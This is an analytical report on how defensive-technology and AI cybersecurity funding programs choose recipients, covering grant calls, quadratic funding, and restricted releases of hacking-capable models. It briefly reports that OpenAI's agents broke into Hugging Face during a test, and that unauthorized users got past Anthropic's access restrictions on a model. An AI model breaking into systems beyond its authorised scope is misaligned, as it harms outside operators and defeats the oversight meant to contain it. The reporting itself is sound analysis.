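- systems with provable security, and cryptography that protects privacy
- computing infrastructure that lets people run AI securely and outside centralized control

Foresight especially welcomes projects that are practical and efficient, that prevent "unhealthy concentration of control", and that use AI to automate defense so that defense keeps up with AI-assisted attacks. It also likes projects that borrow ideas from other disciplines.

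Foresight holds security proposals outside the three listed kinds of work to a "significantly higher bar", and it doesn't accept proposals outside its areas. It therefore makes much of its choice when it writes the list. A project to help hospitals install security updates faster isn't on the list and would probably face the higher bar, but a vulnerability scanner would not, although a scanner is far more useful to an attacker than a faster update is.

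Foresight accepts proposals at any time and reviews them every quarter. Staff first check them for fit and quality, then send the strong ones to technical advisers. Some applicants get written questions or a short call. Foresight aims to decide within eight weeks of the deadline. It can pay larger grants in stages, with later payments depending on progress.

Foresight lets companies apply but requires them to explain why they need a grant. This is a rough test of whether the work depends on the grant, because a company that could raise the money from investors would probably do the work anyway. Foresight's published terms contain no similar test of how much a project could help attackers.

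Foresight describes four examples of security work it has funded:

| Project | What the money paid for |
|---|---|
| Formal threat models | Precise descriptions of the attacks that cryptography should protect AI systems against |
| Evaluation of offensive ability | Realistic hacking exercises that measure how well language models can attack |
| Security training | Simulated attacks that teach professionals to protect companies' AI services |
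| Incident database | A record of AI security incidents, with a framework for managing the risks |

The second project is the most obviously dual-use. Developers need to know how dangerous a model is before they release it, and realistic exercises are a good way to find out. But a developer could also use the exercises to train a model to attack better. Whether the grant helps defenders more than attackers depends on who gets the exercises, and Foresight's short description doesn't cover that.

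The program's grantees include Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich, Harriet Farlow of Mileva Security Labs, the nonprofit OpenMined, and Benjamin Wilson of the forecasting platform Metaculus. In 2025 Foresight announced that it was changing the program's focus and would fund only a few exceptional projects in that year's third round.

### Entrepreneur First's bet on people

Entrepreneur First's 2024 def/acc program chose participants much earlier in a project's life. Once they had found a co-founder and an idea, the program spent another 12 weeks helping them prepare to raise money from investors.

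Entrepreneur First said it was looking for exceptionally talented people. It could hardly have judged how much their technology would help attackers, since most of them presumably hadn't chosen one yet. The program was defensive because of its theme and the people the theme attracted. 80,000 Hours announced during its interview with Buterin that Entrepreneur First had extended the application deadline for listeners inspired by the conversation, so at least some applicants would have heard his argument at length.

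An investor can still steer founders during the program. If a team ends up building something that mostly helps attackers, the investor can decline its option to invest, though it could miss out on its most profitable investment.

The program shows that in 2024 one investor saw defensive technology as a viable field for building companies. Owocki takes it as a sign that institutions now share this view. Evidence that the field is viable would have to come from the companies still having customers several years later.

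### The Launch Sequence's ideas without owners

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, does the reverse. Its Launch Sequence is an open call for projects "that prepare the world for advanced AI", and people can submit an idea they have no intention of working on. Kim (2026), in *What’s wrong with grantmaking?*, describes how it works:

1. Someone sends in an idea, and the institute decides whether it is good enough.
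2. The institute works with the author to turn the idea into a concrete plan, then publishes it.
3. It introduces the author to philanthropic funders and helps look for someone to lead the project.

Authors get $10,000 for a published proposal, and the institute pays $1,000 for smaller ideas that it publishes. These payments are for developing the ideas. Money for the project itself has to come from a philanthropic funder, which can still decline to fund it.

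Kim, who was developing a course for grantmakers, supports this separation. An ordinary application makes a funder judge both whether the project matters and whether this applicant can do it. The people best at seeing what a field needs often have important jobs they won't leave, so their ideas never become applications. Funders can also come up with projects themselves and recruit someone, but they have little time for it. Kim adds that funders sometimes persuade a person to apply and then have to turn that person down.

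The separation could be particularly useful for defensive technology. A reviewer who sees only the plan can ask how it would help attackers without being distracted by an impressive team. Publishing the plan also lets outsiders object before anyone takes a job or spends grant money. However, the terms Kim quotes don't require such a comparison, and "prepare the world for advanced AI" covers much besides defense.

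One drawback of this approach is that the person who will build the project joins after the plan is finished, even though that person often knows best which parts won't work. Some good plans may also never find a leader. Atlas Computing, which Kim also describes, is trying to solve the same problem by employing full-time staff to find neglected problems and define projects around them. This probably gives each problem more sustained attention than a $10,000 payment would, but Atlas has to pay salaries whether or not the ideas are good.

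One reader replied to Kim that predicting whether someone will do good work is much harder than judging finished work, and recommended retroactive funding instead. This is a fair criticism of the last step, because even with an excellent plan, a funder still has to guess who can carry it out.

### TheDAO Security Fund

TheDAO Security Fund is financed with ETH left unclaimed after a theft from The DAO, an investment fund that ran on Ethereum. In June 2016, an attacker used a flaw in The DAO's code to take about $60 million in ETH. Ethereum's users agreed to change the blockchain's records so that the owners could get their money back. About 75,000 ETH, much of it from overpayments and other cases without a clear owner, remained unclaimed for nearly a decade while its value rose.

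In January 2026 the volunteers who looked after this money announced that they would use it for Ethereum's security. They would stake about 69,420 ETH, locking it up to help run the network in return for regular payments, and spend only that income. The original owners can still make claims. Gitcoin's *TheDAO Security Fund* (2026) puts the expected income at $8 million a year, based on a return of 3.5–4%. That return would produce roughly 2,400 to 2,800 ETH a year, worth about $5.3–6.1 million at the spring 2026 price of about $2,180 per ETH.

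Seven curators oversee the fund, including Buterin, Taylor Monahan of the wallet company MetaMask, Griff Green of the donation platform Giveth, and a researcher known as pcaversaccio from SEAL 911, a volunteer group that helps people during hacks.

TheDAO Security Fund made its first grants directly, without a donor vote. It gave 133.7 ETH to the volunteers at SEAL 911 and 69 ETH to SEAL, the nonprofit behind it, plus small daily payments to both. In its announcement, the fund called the decision a "no-brainer" and the groups' impact "unmeasurable".

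SEAL 911 is easy to defend because emergency help for people whose wallets are under attack is of almost no use to attackers. However, one of the seven curators belongs to the group that got the larger grant, and it is unclear from the announcement whether that curator took part in the decision. The fund promised to distribute later money through rounds in which more people had a say.

### How quadratic funding works

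The fund put up 500 ETH for its first such round and chose quadratic funding, a method Buterin helped develop. Members of the public donate to the projects they like, and the fund adds a subsidy that depends on both the number of donors and the amount they gave.

If c stands for each person's donation to a project, the subsidy is

(Σ√c)² − Σc.

To calculate the subsidy, take the square root of each donation, add the roots together, square the total, and subtract the amount donated. If 100 people give $1 each, every root is 1 and the roots add up to 100. Squaring that gives 10,000, and subtracting the $100 in donations leaves a subsidy of $9,900. If one person gives $100, the root is 10 and its square is 100, so the subsidy is zero.

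When everyone gives the same amount, the subsidy is the total donated multiplied by one less than the number of donors. This can quickly exceed any real budget, so organizers scale all the subsidies down until they fit the pool. The last column below shows the subsidies if four projects, each with $100 in donations, had to share $1,000.

| Donations | Subsidy before scaling | Share of a $1,000 pool |
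|---|---|---|
| 1 of $100 | $0 | $0 |
| 4 of $25 | $300 | $24 |
| 25 of $4 | $2,400 | $190 |
| 100 of $1 | $9,900 | $786 |

The method is based on the theory that a project with many small donors probably benefits many people, each of whom has little reason to pay for it alone. This is true of a lot of security work, including free tools that protect anyone who uses a wallet. The formula measures how widely people support a project, so whether the project works or could help attackers affects the result only if donors consider it.

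### Rules and experts in the 2026 round

According to EtherWorld's *TheDAO Security Fund Deploys Its First $1M* (2026), the fund supplied the money, the Ethereum Foundation's grants team decided which kinds of projects were eligible, and Giveth ran the grant round. Almost any work on Ethereum's security qualified, from formal verification and anti-phishing tools to legal help for white-hat hackers. Reviewers accepted 134 of the more than 250 projects that applied.

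The organizers departed from the plain formula by giving extra weight to recognized security experts. They planned to name 200. Green drafted ten weighted criteria for choosing them, including a record of responding to attacks and public evidence of past work. An AI agent checked each applicant's claims against public records and scored them. The seven curators received expert badges automatically.

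Each expert votes from a secret wallet, because the field is small enough that people might otherwise donate to please their friends. According to EtherWorld's *An Introduction to Ethereum’s DAO-Funded Security Model* (2026), only Green and a few people at Giveth know which wallet belongs to whom, so the system depends on trusting them. Nobody else can tell whether an expert used the extra weight to support his or her own project.

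EtherWorld first reported that an expert's donation would have about twice the normal effect, and later that it had a multiplier of four. These could be the same rule, since multiplying a donation by four doubles its square root, or the organizers may have changed the rule.

### What the donors chose

The round ran from April 23 to May 14, 2026. By the end, the pool had grown to 637.4 ETH, or about $1.4 million, mainly because the trading firm Wintermute added $200,000 after donations closed. The fullest account of the results is EtherWorld's *Ethereum Security QF Round Closes With Record 637 ETH Matching Pool* (2026), though its praise for the round is less useful than its figures because EtherWorld was Giveth's media partner.

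Altogether, 3,934 people made 13,805 donations worth just over $315,000. On average, each dollar they gave directed more than four dollars from the pool. These projects received the most:

| Project | What it does | Subsidy (ETH) |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL 911 | Emergency help during attacks | 31.2 |
| The Red Guild | Security education and research | 27.8 |
| ZachXBT | Investigations of crypto crime | 25.4 |
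| Revoke.cash | Lets users cancel risky permissions on their wallets | 22.1 |

The four together got about 17% of the pool. All 134 projects got an average of 4.8 ETH, or a little over $10,000. No project could receive more than 5% of the pool, and every eligible project got at least a third of an ETH, roughly $700.

Three other SEAL projects reached the top ten. The 5% limit applied to each project, so an organization with several good entries could collect more than 5% in total. EtherWorld suggests that future rounds should prevent any group of related projects from dominating.

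SEAL 911 had earlier received 133.7 ETH from the curators, over four times what it won through the donors' vote in the round. The donors' choice might confirm that the curators had judged well, but the earlier grant had also given SEAL 911 a lot of publicity, which may have influenced the vote.

Of the 200 experts, 172 donated. Giveth's *A Month Focused on Ethereum Security* mentions that the security company CertiK provided $50,000 for experts to give away, so some were not donating their own money. Split evenly among the 200, it would be $250 each. CertiK's money may partly explain the unusually large number of donors that EtherWorld noticed in the $100–500 range and took as a sign of conviction.

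### Popularity

The main criticism of quadratic funding comes from Buterin himself, who writes in *d/acc* that it easily turns into a popularity contest. Projects have to spend a lot of effort campaigning. Apps that people use every day attract donations, while a small piece of code those apps depend on gets nothing, because hardly anyone knows it exists.

The 2026 round gave some support to this criticism. Giveth's instructions for applicants ended with promoting their project to donors, and Giveth offered them time to speak in live audio sessions on X. With two days left, Blockscout (2026), which makes a tool for looking up transactions, asked its readers for support. Blockscout finished in the top ten, but EtherWorld still wondered whether infrastructure like Blockscout's attracts less money than emergency response because it stirs less emotion.

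EtherWorld argues that a public round gives security workers exposure they wouldn't otherwise have, because much of their work is invisible and they rarely have large followings. That is plausible for projects that had never asked the public for money. The extra weight for experts should also help, because specialists are more likely to know about an obscure but important library. But more than 3,700 other donors outnumbered the 172 experts, so a project known only to specialists would still have struggled against a famous one.

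Experts can also have personal ties, a problem Buterin noticed with Optimism's judges. A round that mixes experts with the public can reduce both distortions or end up with some of each. Giveth has published a dashboard that lets anyone change the round's settings and see how the grants would have changed. It could show exactly how much difference the experts made, but not whether they were right.

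Buterin's answer is a newer method called deep funding, which asks jurors which of two projects contributed more to a third, and by how much. Each juror gets only a few of these comparisons. Anyone can submit an AI model that fills in the rest, and the final answer combines the models that best agree with the jurors. Deep funding uses comparisons because people are bad at answering questions like how much a project is worth to the world. In one well-known study, people offered about $80 to save birds whether there were 2,000 or 200,000 of them.

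An obscure library can do well under this method because some of a popular app's credit goes to the code it relies on. The method would probably help most with widely used but overlooked open-source software. But the jurors' main question is still how much a project contributed to something valuable, and they would need a different question to account for attackers.

### Fake identities

Quadratic funding is also vulnerable to a simple fraud called a sybil attack, in which one person poses as many donors. A $100 donation from one account earns a project no subsidy on its own, but if the donor splits it into $1 donations from 100 accounts, the formula adds $9,900. If the donor secretly runs the project, they get the $100 back and can reuse it, so the fraud costs almost nothing.

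The organizers required donors to be recognized experts or to get a high enough score from Human Passport, a service that estimates whether an account belongs to a unique person. Giveth counted only donations of at least $1 and excluded money that had already passed through a project. Analysts then looked for groups of linked accounts and removed them from the calculation, although the projects kept those accounts' donations.

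The last defense was a different formula, COCM, which checks whether a project's donors behave like independent people. If the same group of accounts always gives to the same projects, each account counts for less. In the extreme case, a formula could treat 100 such accounts as one donor, and their $100 would earn nothing. Real cases fall between $0 and $9,900.

These defenses can hurt honest projects, as happened in an October 2025 round that Giveth ran with Gitcoin, another platform for this kind of funding. A security project called Recon came fifth of 48 in money raised and 13th in number of donors, but only 28th in subsidy. When its co-founder asked why in the discussion below Gitcoin's *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* (2025), an organizer replied that only nine of Recon's donations, worth about $150, had met the rules. Four of those nine came from people who had donated only to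 Recon, and COCM gives such donors much less weight.

The reply explains the result, and Recon's co-founder accepted it politely. But a specialized project may well have supporters who care about no other project in the round, and the formula can't distinguish a small, loyal audience from a group of accounts that somebody has organized.

The same round shows how little funding under the new formula can depend on the number of donors. Ten projects reached the $10,000 limit. One was Human Passport, which had about 600 donors and whose scores helped decide which donors counted. Another had 29 donors. The organizers would say that those 29 were more varied, which COCM rewards.

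Giveth's analysts also searched by hand for fake donors in that round. They found some that had passed the identity checks, but removing them made no practical difference after COCM. This is encouraging, though it covers only the fakes they found.

### Owocki's five criteria

In April 2026 a Gitcoin founder proposed a way to judge defensive projects directly. Owocki (2026), in *d/acc Ecosystem*, argues that a fund should go beyond asking whether a technology is defensive and ask whether it reduces harm overall. He suggests five criteria:

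1. **Threat-model clarity.** What exactly does the technology protect against, how likely is that threat, and how bad would it be?
2. **Defense-offense ratio.** Does it mainly help defenders, or does it also give attackers something substantial?
3. **Accessibility.** Is it open source, affordable and usable by people who aren't experts?
4. **Resilience.** Does it remove single points of failure, or help a system keep working when part of it breaks?
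5. **Retroactive evidence.** Has it already protected anyone?

The criteria give a mixed result for the messaging app Session. The threat is clear, since the app protects people from anyone who wants to map their contacts. Its code is open, and no single relay is essential. The second criterion is difficult because the app gives criminals the same protection. Owocki considers vaccination and clean water purely defensive, but cites encryption as a technology that needs careful judgment on this criterion.

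The second criterion comes close to explicit offense-defense reasoning, but none of the five covers whether someone else would soon build the same thing. Owocki separately discusses neglected fields and mentions that open security software and disease monitoring are underfunded. A fund could use neglectedness as a first filter, but a neglected field can still contain a project that would have gone ahead without the grant.

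The criteria can also conflict. For example, publishing a vulnerability scanner would raise its score on the third criterion but lower it on the second. Owocki offers no weights or scale to resolve such conflicts. The last criterion favors established projects, which have had time to collect evidence, over new ones that may need the money more.

No fund appears to have used the framework to decide a grant. Owocki presented it as a proposal and listed dedicated funding, with criteria suited to defense, among the things the field still needed. Entrepreneur First's 2024 program and Foresight's 2025 call came before the framework. The Ethereum round started three weeks after he published it, but the organizers had already announced in March what kinds of project could enter. Donors chose among the accepted projects and could give for any reason.

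## Programs that choose defenders instead of technologies

A funder can also choose whom to help instead of which technology to fund. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both had AI models that were very good at breaking into computers, and they gave selected defenders access that the general public didn't get. The Common Good Cyber Fund, which pools government and charitable money, pays nonprofits that already help other people stay secure.

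The AI companies take the dual-use capability as given because they have already built it and expect others to catch up. They can still influence who gets it first, which made the difference between 7 and 21 zero-days in the scanner example.

### Anthropic's restricted release

In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced on April 7 that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. Eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. By then the model had found thousands of serious flaws. One of them, a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

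Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to open-source security organizations, so cash made up about 4% of the total. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million tokens of output.

*Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains more fully how Anthropic chose recipients when it added about 150 organizations in June. A successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic, and for most of them Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Choosing organizations by the potential harm from an attack favors suppliers whose code many others depend on. A small town's water company wouldn't qualify, though it would benefit if the maker of its control software did.

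Outsiders could do little to influence these decisions except ask. *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (Axios, 2026) reported that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

In August Anthropic began offering the model's results without access to the model. It argued in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the risk is greatest when a user can prompt the model directly. A customer who receives only a suggested patch can't ask for an attack program. Anthropic also set up a $35 million fund for open-source security, again made up of credits.

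By October, security teams could apply for access through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three tiers.

| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Investigating attacks, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorized break-in tests, writing attack code | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks |
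| Specialized | Authorized attacks on systems such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | None |

Applicants must provide more evidence for more dangerous access. An individual applying for the Defense tier shows a government ID and describes the work. A security-testing firm that wants Red Team access can cite a recognized accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either needs at least two certified testers, a year-old business registration, and either a client reference or a recent report or contract. Anthropic reviews applications for the Specialized tier together with the US government, and it moved the existing Glasswing members into that tier.

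### Who gets OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI launched Daybreak, its own program for vetted defenders, in May 2026 and split it into two tiers in August, according to *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools* (Coker, 2026). Daybreak Blue gives defenders OpenAI's ordinary models with fewer refusals. Daybreak Red adds models specialized for cybersecurity, which approved organizations can use for work such as writing and testing attacks.

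On September 3, OpenAI announced *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), a $1 billion commitment to defenders with small budgets. It prioritizes water and wastewater systems, electric grid operators, state and local governments, community and regional banks, nonprofits, and open-source maintainers. The program started in the United States, and OpenAI extended Daybreak access to Ukraine three weeks later.

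Applicants must pass separate checks for OpenAI's Daybreak credits and for access to its models. In the credit application form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, OpenAI asks what the organization protects and how credits would help it find and fix vulnerabilities, and warns that applying guarantees neither funding nor access. For model access, OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Neither the credit form nor the page on model access gives weights or a minimum score.

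Individuals can apply only for Blue. They need a paid account, an identity check and a physical security key (a small device that prevents someone with a stolen password from logging in). Organizations may use Daybreak only on systems they own or have permission to test, and they may not resell access or pass it on to customers.

Besides access to the models, recipients can get training and technical help. OpenAI is running a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which helps US state and local bodies deal with cyber threats. Staff from both organizations will help an initial group of public agencies and water systems check what the models find and arrange repairs. OpenAI hasn't said how large this group is, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*.

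### How much of the billion is cash

None of the $1 billion appears to be cash for the recipients. OpenAI's announcement lists subsidized access, training, technical support and partnerships, and OpenAI labels the whole sum "Daybreak credits" in a banner on its *Daybreak* page. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* notes that OpenAI hasn't given a list price to measure the discount against.

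The size of the discount makes a large difference to what recipients pay. A water company that uses models worth $100,000 at the normal price receives a $100,000 subsidy if access is free. If access is half price, the subsidy is $50,000 and the company pays the other $50,000. If OpenAI delivered the whole billion as half-price access, recipients would pay it another billion. In either case, OpenAI's cost is mainly the computing, which may be well below its normal price.

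A week after the pledge, OpenAI promised in *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) to approve every verified US government body for Daybreak Blue at a 50% discount. They pay the full commercial price for Red. OpenAI said the offer builds on the $1 billion commitment but didn't specify whether the discounts count toward it.

OpenAI wants recipients to use the $1 billion within six months, or about $5.5 million a day. An equal split among the roughly 2,000 organizations and workspaces that already had Daybreak would give each $500,000. A small utility would struggle to use that much, so either many more organizations have to join or large users will take most of the money. DARPA had far less to give away, and it left unspent about 40% of the follow-up prize money for finalists in its AI Cyber Challenge.

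### The Common Good Cyber Fund

On December 2 the Internet Society Foundation awarded $3.85 million through the Common Good Cyber Fund to 14 nonprofits in eight countries. The money comes from the Internet Society, Craig Newmark Philanthropies and the governments of Britain, Germany, the Netherlands, Canada and Australia (Afonso, 2026, *Announcing the 2026 Common Good Cyber Fund Grantees*). The two-year grants average $275,000, or about $137,500 a year.

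The fund chose the grantees after its first worldwide open call, with strategic advice from a committee chaired by the Global Cyber Alliance. All the recipients are nonprofits. The fund's stated purposes suggest what it was looking for: sustaining essential security services, protecting the internet's critical infrastructure, and helping people at high risk, such as journalists and human rights groups. It is less clear how it ranked applicants.

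Five of the grants support security infrastructure that serves the public, and seven go to practical protection for people and organizations under serious threat. The other two pay for coordination, shared capabilities and standards. Access Now will use its $300,000 to support local help desks and groups that respond to surveillance and censorship, partly through smaller grants of its own. ARTICLE 19, also with $300,000, will expand a help desk for journalists and activists targeted by foreign governments. It will investigate attacks, check people's security and train local specialists.

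OpenAI's pledge is about 260 times as large, but a nonprofit can use a grant to pay help desk staff who answer journalists' calls, which it can't do with model credits. Attackers also have little use for a help desk, so the fund doesn't need to keep a dangerous tool away from them. The fund's work is harder to scale, though, because each additional person it helps takes more staff time, while a company can give its model to thousands of organizations at once.

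### The defenders' window

On August 27 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, called for a "global surge" in cyber defense. Otto (2026), in *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*, reported that banks, payment companies and security firms had signed too. The letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, makes roughly this argument:

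1. Attacks using AI will become much more common and sophisticated within months, because models all over the world are improving.
2. Computer systems contain weaknesses that have built up for years, such as old bugs, missing updates and accounts with too many permissions.
3. AI already lets defenders find and fix these weaknesses faster and more cheaply.
4. Defenders who act now can therefore remove many of the weaknesses before attackers are able to exploit them.

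The signatories call this period the defenders' window. They want AI companies to provide access, funding and training, and they want governments to pay for the defense of essential services and speed up trusted-access programs.

In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, writes that the company began restricting its cyber capabilities to trusted defenders to give them an advantage over attackers. He also expects defenders to gain more in the long run, because AI could write much more secure code and make formal verification practical. As a small example, he asked a publicly available model to check his personal website. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour.

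The formula from the scanner example shows how much a head start could help. Suppose a system has 100 flaws and attackers will eventually find 30. If defenders have fixed 30 by then, attackers can expect 21 zero-days. If a head start lets defenders fix 60, the number falls to 12. But if defenders find 60 and have time to repair only 15, attackers can expect about 26. The benefit depends on defenders repairing the flaws they find, and on attackers not getting the same tool in the meantime.

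### Keeping the models from attackers

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum got past Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview the day the company announced the model, and kept using it regularly. Fortune (2026) reported that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's practices that had leaked from another company. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a supplier's systems.

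The group reportedly didn't use the model for cyberattacks, so the known harm was small. But the incident happened when Anthropic had given access to only about 50 organizations, and a program for thousands will have many more contractors and accounts to protect. Anthropic's current rules address part of the problem by requiring background checks and devices under the organization's control for the two higher tiers. Anthropic also keeps records of most use so that it can look for abuse.

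Vetting customers also can't prevent accidents at the AI company itself. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Brockman writes that the agents combined previously unknown flaws with passwords and other credentials that had leaked online.

Stricter controls can also hinder defenders. When Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos models, in June, it redirected some high-risk security requests to a weaker model. Its head of product management for research told Axios that this would affect some legitimate work too. A volunteer maintainer without company support is also more likely to give up on applying than a bank with a compliance department.

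### Repairing what the models find

The best evidence on repairs comes from Anthropic's May 22 update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). The project's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in their software. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, and the model estimated that 6,202 of the flaws it found were serious. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and found that about 91% were real flaws and 62% were as serious as estimated.

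By then Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them, or 14%. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. The 14% partly reflects timing, since maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public and many reports were recent. Anthropic also thinks it missed some unannounced fixes. Still, it acknowledged that the model was adding work to an already overloaded system.

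Organizations with their own engineers did much better at fixing flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using Anthropic's Claude Security product, which then ran on a publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the fact that companies were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

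OpenAI's priority recipients may have even less capacity than the volunteers. The Next Web's reporter writes that a rural water authority with a better scanner "still has the same two engineers". Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) adds that many of these organizations need more people who know how to protect physical systems. A programmer can test a repaired website in minutes, but a mistake in the software that controls a water pump could interrupt the supply.

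OpenAI's pilot with the Multi-State center is meant to help with this. In an encouraging precedent, OpenAI had earlier offered US states and utilities up to $1 million in credits and technical help after attacks on water systems. According to OpenAI, the teams developed and confirmed fixes while the water kept running. OpenAI did not say how many flaws or utilities were involved, so it is hard to judge how well this approach would work across the country.

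Ukraine is probably a better match for the program. Its national response team handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025, according to OpenAI, so it has many people who know how to act on a warning. Dmytro Kushneruk, Ukraine's consul general in San Francisco, said at the launch that the aim was to make these defenders faster, not replace them (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Ukraine partner on 'Daybreak' program to protect power grids*).

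### How long the lead lasts

In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months. Brockman was less optimistic in August, writing that open-weight models were only a few months behind the best models in cybersecurity. Anyone can download and run open-weight models, so companies cannot vet their users.

A few months is enough for some repairs. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found, and a browser can then update itself on millions of computers. But many utilities run old equipment that they can't update without interrupting service. Replacing that equipment can take far longer than the window is likely to last, and the open letter recommends other protections in the meantime.

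OpenAI's six months end in early March 2027. By then, on Brockman's account, attackers may well have downloaded something close to what Daybreak offered in September.

The subsidy would still be worthwhile because, as the scanner example showed, defenders gain from using a tool even when attackers have it too. The lead matters much more when deciding whether to restrict a model, because restrictions slow down legitimate users and do little good once attackers have an equivalent. The companies cite the same lead to justify both policies, but the case for subsidies is considerably stronger.

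### Subsidizing one's own product

OpenAI and Anthropic have a conflict of interest when they subsidize their own models. They decide which defenders get help, set the price that determines how large the help looks, and sell the same product to recipients afterward. Both are also preparing to go public, which The Next Web notes gives them a reason to show that powerful models come with visible protections. Their warnings about AI attacks may be right, but those warnings also increase demand for their products.

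Organizations that start with a free trial can end up paying a lot to keep using the product. Forrester's *OpenAI’s Daybreak Promises To Improve AppSec But Introduces A New Pricing Model* advises security managers to expect higher costs, because customers pay for every token and systems with several AI agents use a lot of them. Forrester also expects companies to keep paying for most of their existing security tools. OpenAI's discount for governments runs until the end of 2028. By then, many agencies will have organized their work around its products, so switching to a competitor would mean retraining staff and rebuilding routines.

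OpenAI argues that the defenders with the greatest need can't pay. Many water companies, community banks and local governments protect complex, aging systems with few staff and little money. If only large companies could afford the best models, attackers would turn to everyone else. A company can also give away far more of its own product than it could give in cash, and OpenAI loses no sales by giving Daybreak to a town that would never have bought it.

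This is a good argument for paying for defenders' access to AI, but a weaker one for paying only for access to OpenAI's models. Brockman writes that there are plenty of competitors and that the specific tool matters less than getting capable AI to defenders. Credits that work with any supplier would meet that goal, and cash would also let a utility hire the engineer it lacks. OpenAI would probably give much less on those terms. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be the best place for work like Project Glasswing. Such a body could choose recipients without a product to sell, though it would still depend on the companies for the models.

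## Whether the selections reflect explicit offense-defense reasoning

Most of these programs compare attackers with defenders when they explain why their field matters, but none makes that comparison a criterion for choosing among applicants.

The table covers eight programs and the four points at which a funder can compare offense and defense. "Stated" means the funder's published text compares what attackers can do or gain with what defenders can do or gain. "Implied" means the text discusses attackers, misuse, or what would happen without the money, but doesn't compare the two sides. A promise to make software safer doesn't count, because every program promises that. "Stated" is a looser standard than explicit offense-defense reasoning, which also requires a comparison with what would happen without the funding.

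The Foresight Institute's wording comes from its security call and its guidelines for applicants, *AI Safety Grant Program* (2025). The Launch Sequence's wording comes from the January 2026 call by the Institute for Progress (IFP). The table leaves out Entrepreneur First, the Common Good Cyber Fund and Buterin's own gifts because little is public about how these funders ranked candidates.

| Program | Choice of field | Criteria for choosing | Conditions on recipients | Later evaluation |
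|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge (DARPA) | Implied: "an expanding attack surface for malicious actors" | Absent: "Justification of feasibility" and "Technical Approach" make up 70% | Implied: a system with "other missions" needs clearance | Absent: counts of flaws found and patched |
| Safeguarded AI, machine learning (ARIA) | Implied: "potential externalities in case of insufficient risk management or security" | Implied: "governance and security" is part of a main criterion | Implied: "serious measures in place to avoid leaks" | Implied: progress compared with "off-the-shelf tools" |
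| Safeguarded AI, cybersecurity (ARIA) | Stated: attackers need one way in, while defenders must guard them all | Implied: applicants identify major ethical, legal and regulatory risks | Absent: open specifications and proofs | Implied: a red team attacks the software in every eight-week cycle |
| Security grants (Foresight) | Stated: older methods can't match "the speed, scale, and complexity of AI-supported attacks" | Implied: a preference for work that keeps up with "AI-supported offense" | Absent: "due diligence" on the applicant | Absent: progress against agreed milestones |
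| Launch Sequence (IFP) | Stated: "The same capabilities that automate cyberdefense can automate cyberattacks" | Implied: "why market forces will not solve it fast enough" | Absent: "no claim over any IP" | Absent: bills and funding that followed from the plans |
| TheDAO Security Fund | Absent: almost any work on Ethereum's security | Absent: donations, with extra weight for experts | Absent: a limit of 5% of the pool per project | Absent: a dashboard for testing other voting rules |
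| Mythos access (Anthropic) | Stated: defenders should fix flaws before similar models spread | Implied: how many people an attack could harm, and the applicant's own security | Stated: the risk is greatest when a user can prompt the model directly | Implied: a search of usage records for abuse |
| Daybreak (OpenAI) | Stated: "close security gaps before attackers seize them" | Implied: the applicant's identity, risks and intended use | Stated: restricted access gives trusted defenders an advantage over attackers | Absent: credits used within six months |

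### How far the pattern holds

Five of the eight programs state the offense-defense comparison when explaining their field, and two more come close. IFP goes furthest. It calls AI dual-use, wants a world in which defensive technologies are "structurally advantaged", and considers only projects that the market won't build soon enough. Its call contains all three parts of explicit offense-defense reasoning, though it applies them to a whole field and gives no estimates. DARPA was more one-sided. In its rules, it cited malicious actors and the promise of AI for protecting code to justify the contest, but didn't mention in that justification that the same AI could help those actors.

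Only the two AI companies justify their conditions on recipients by comparing attackers with defenders. Foresight asks grantees for a detailed budget, a list of directors, disclosure of any criminal proceedings, and progress reports twice a year. It leaves grantees to point out anything that should stay confidential.

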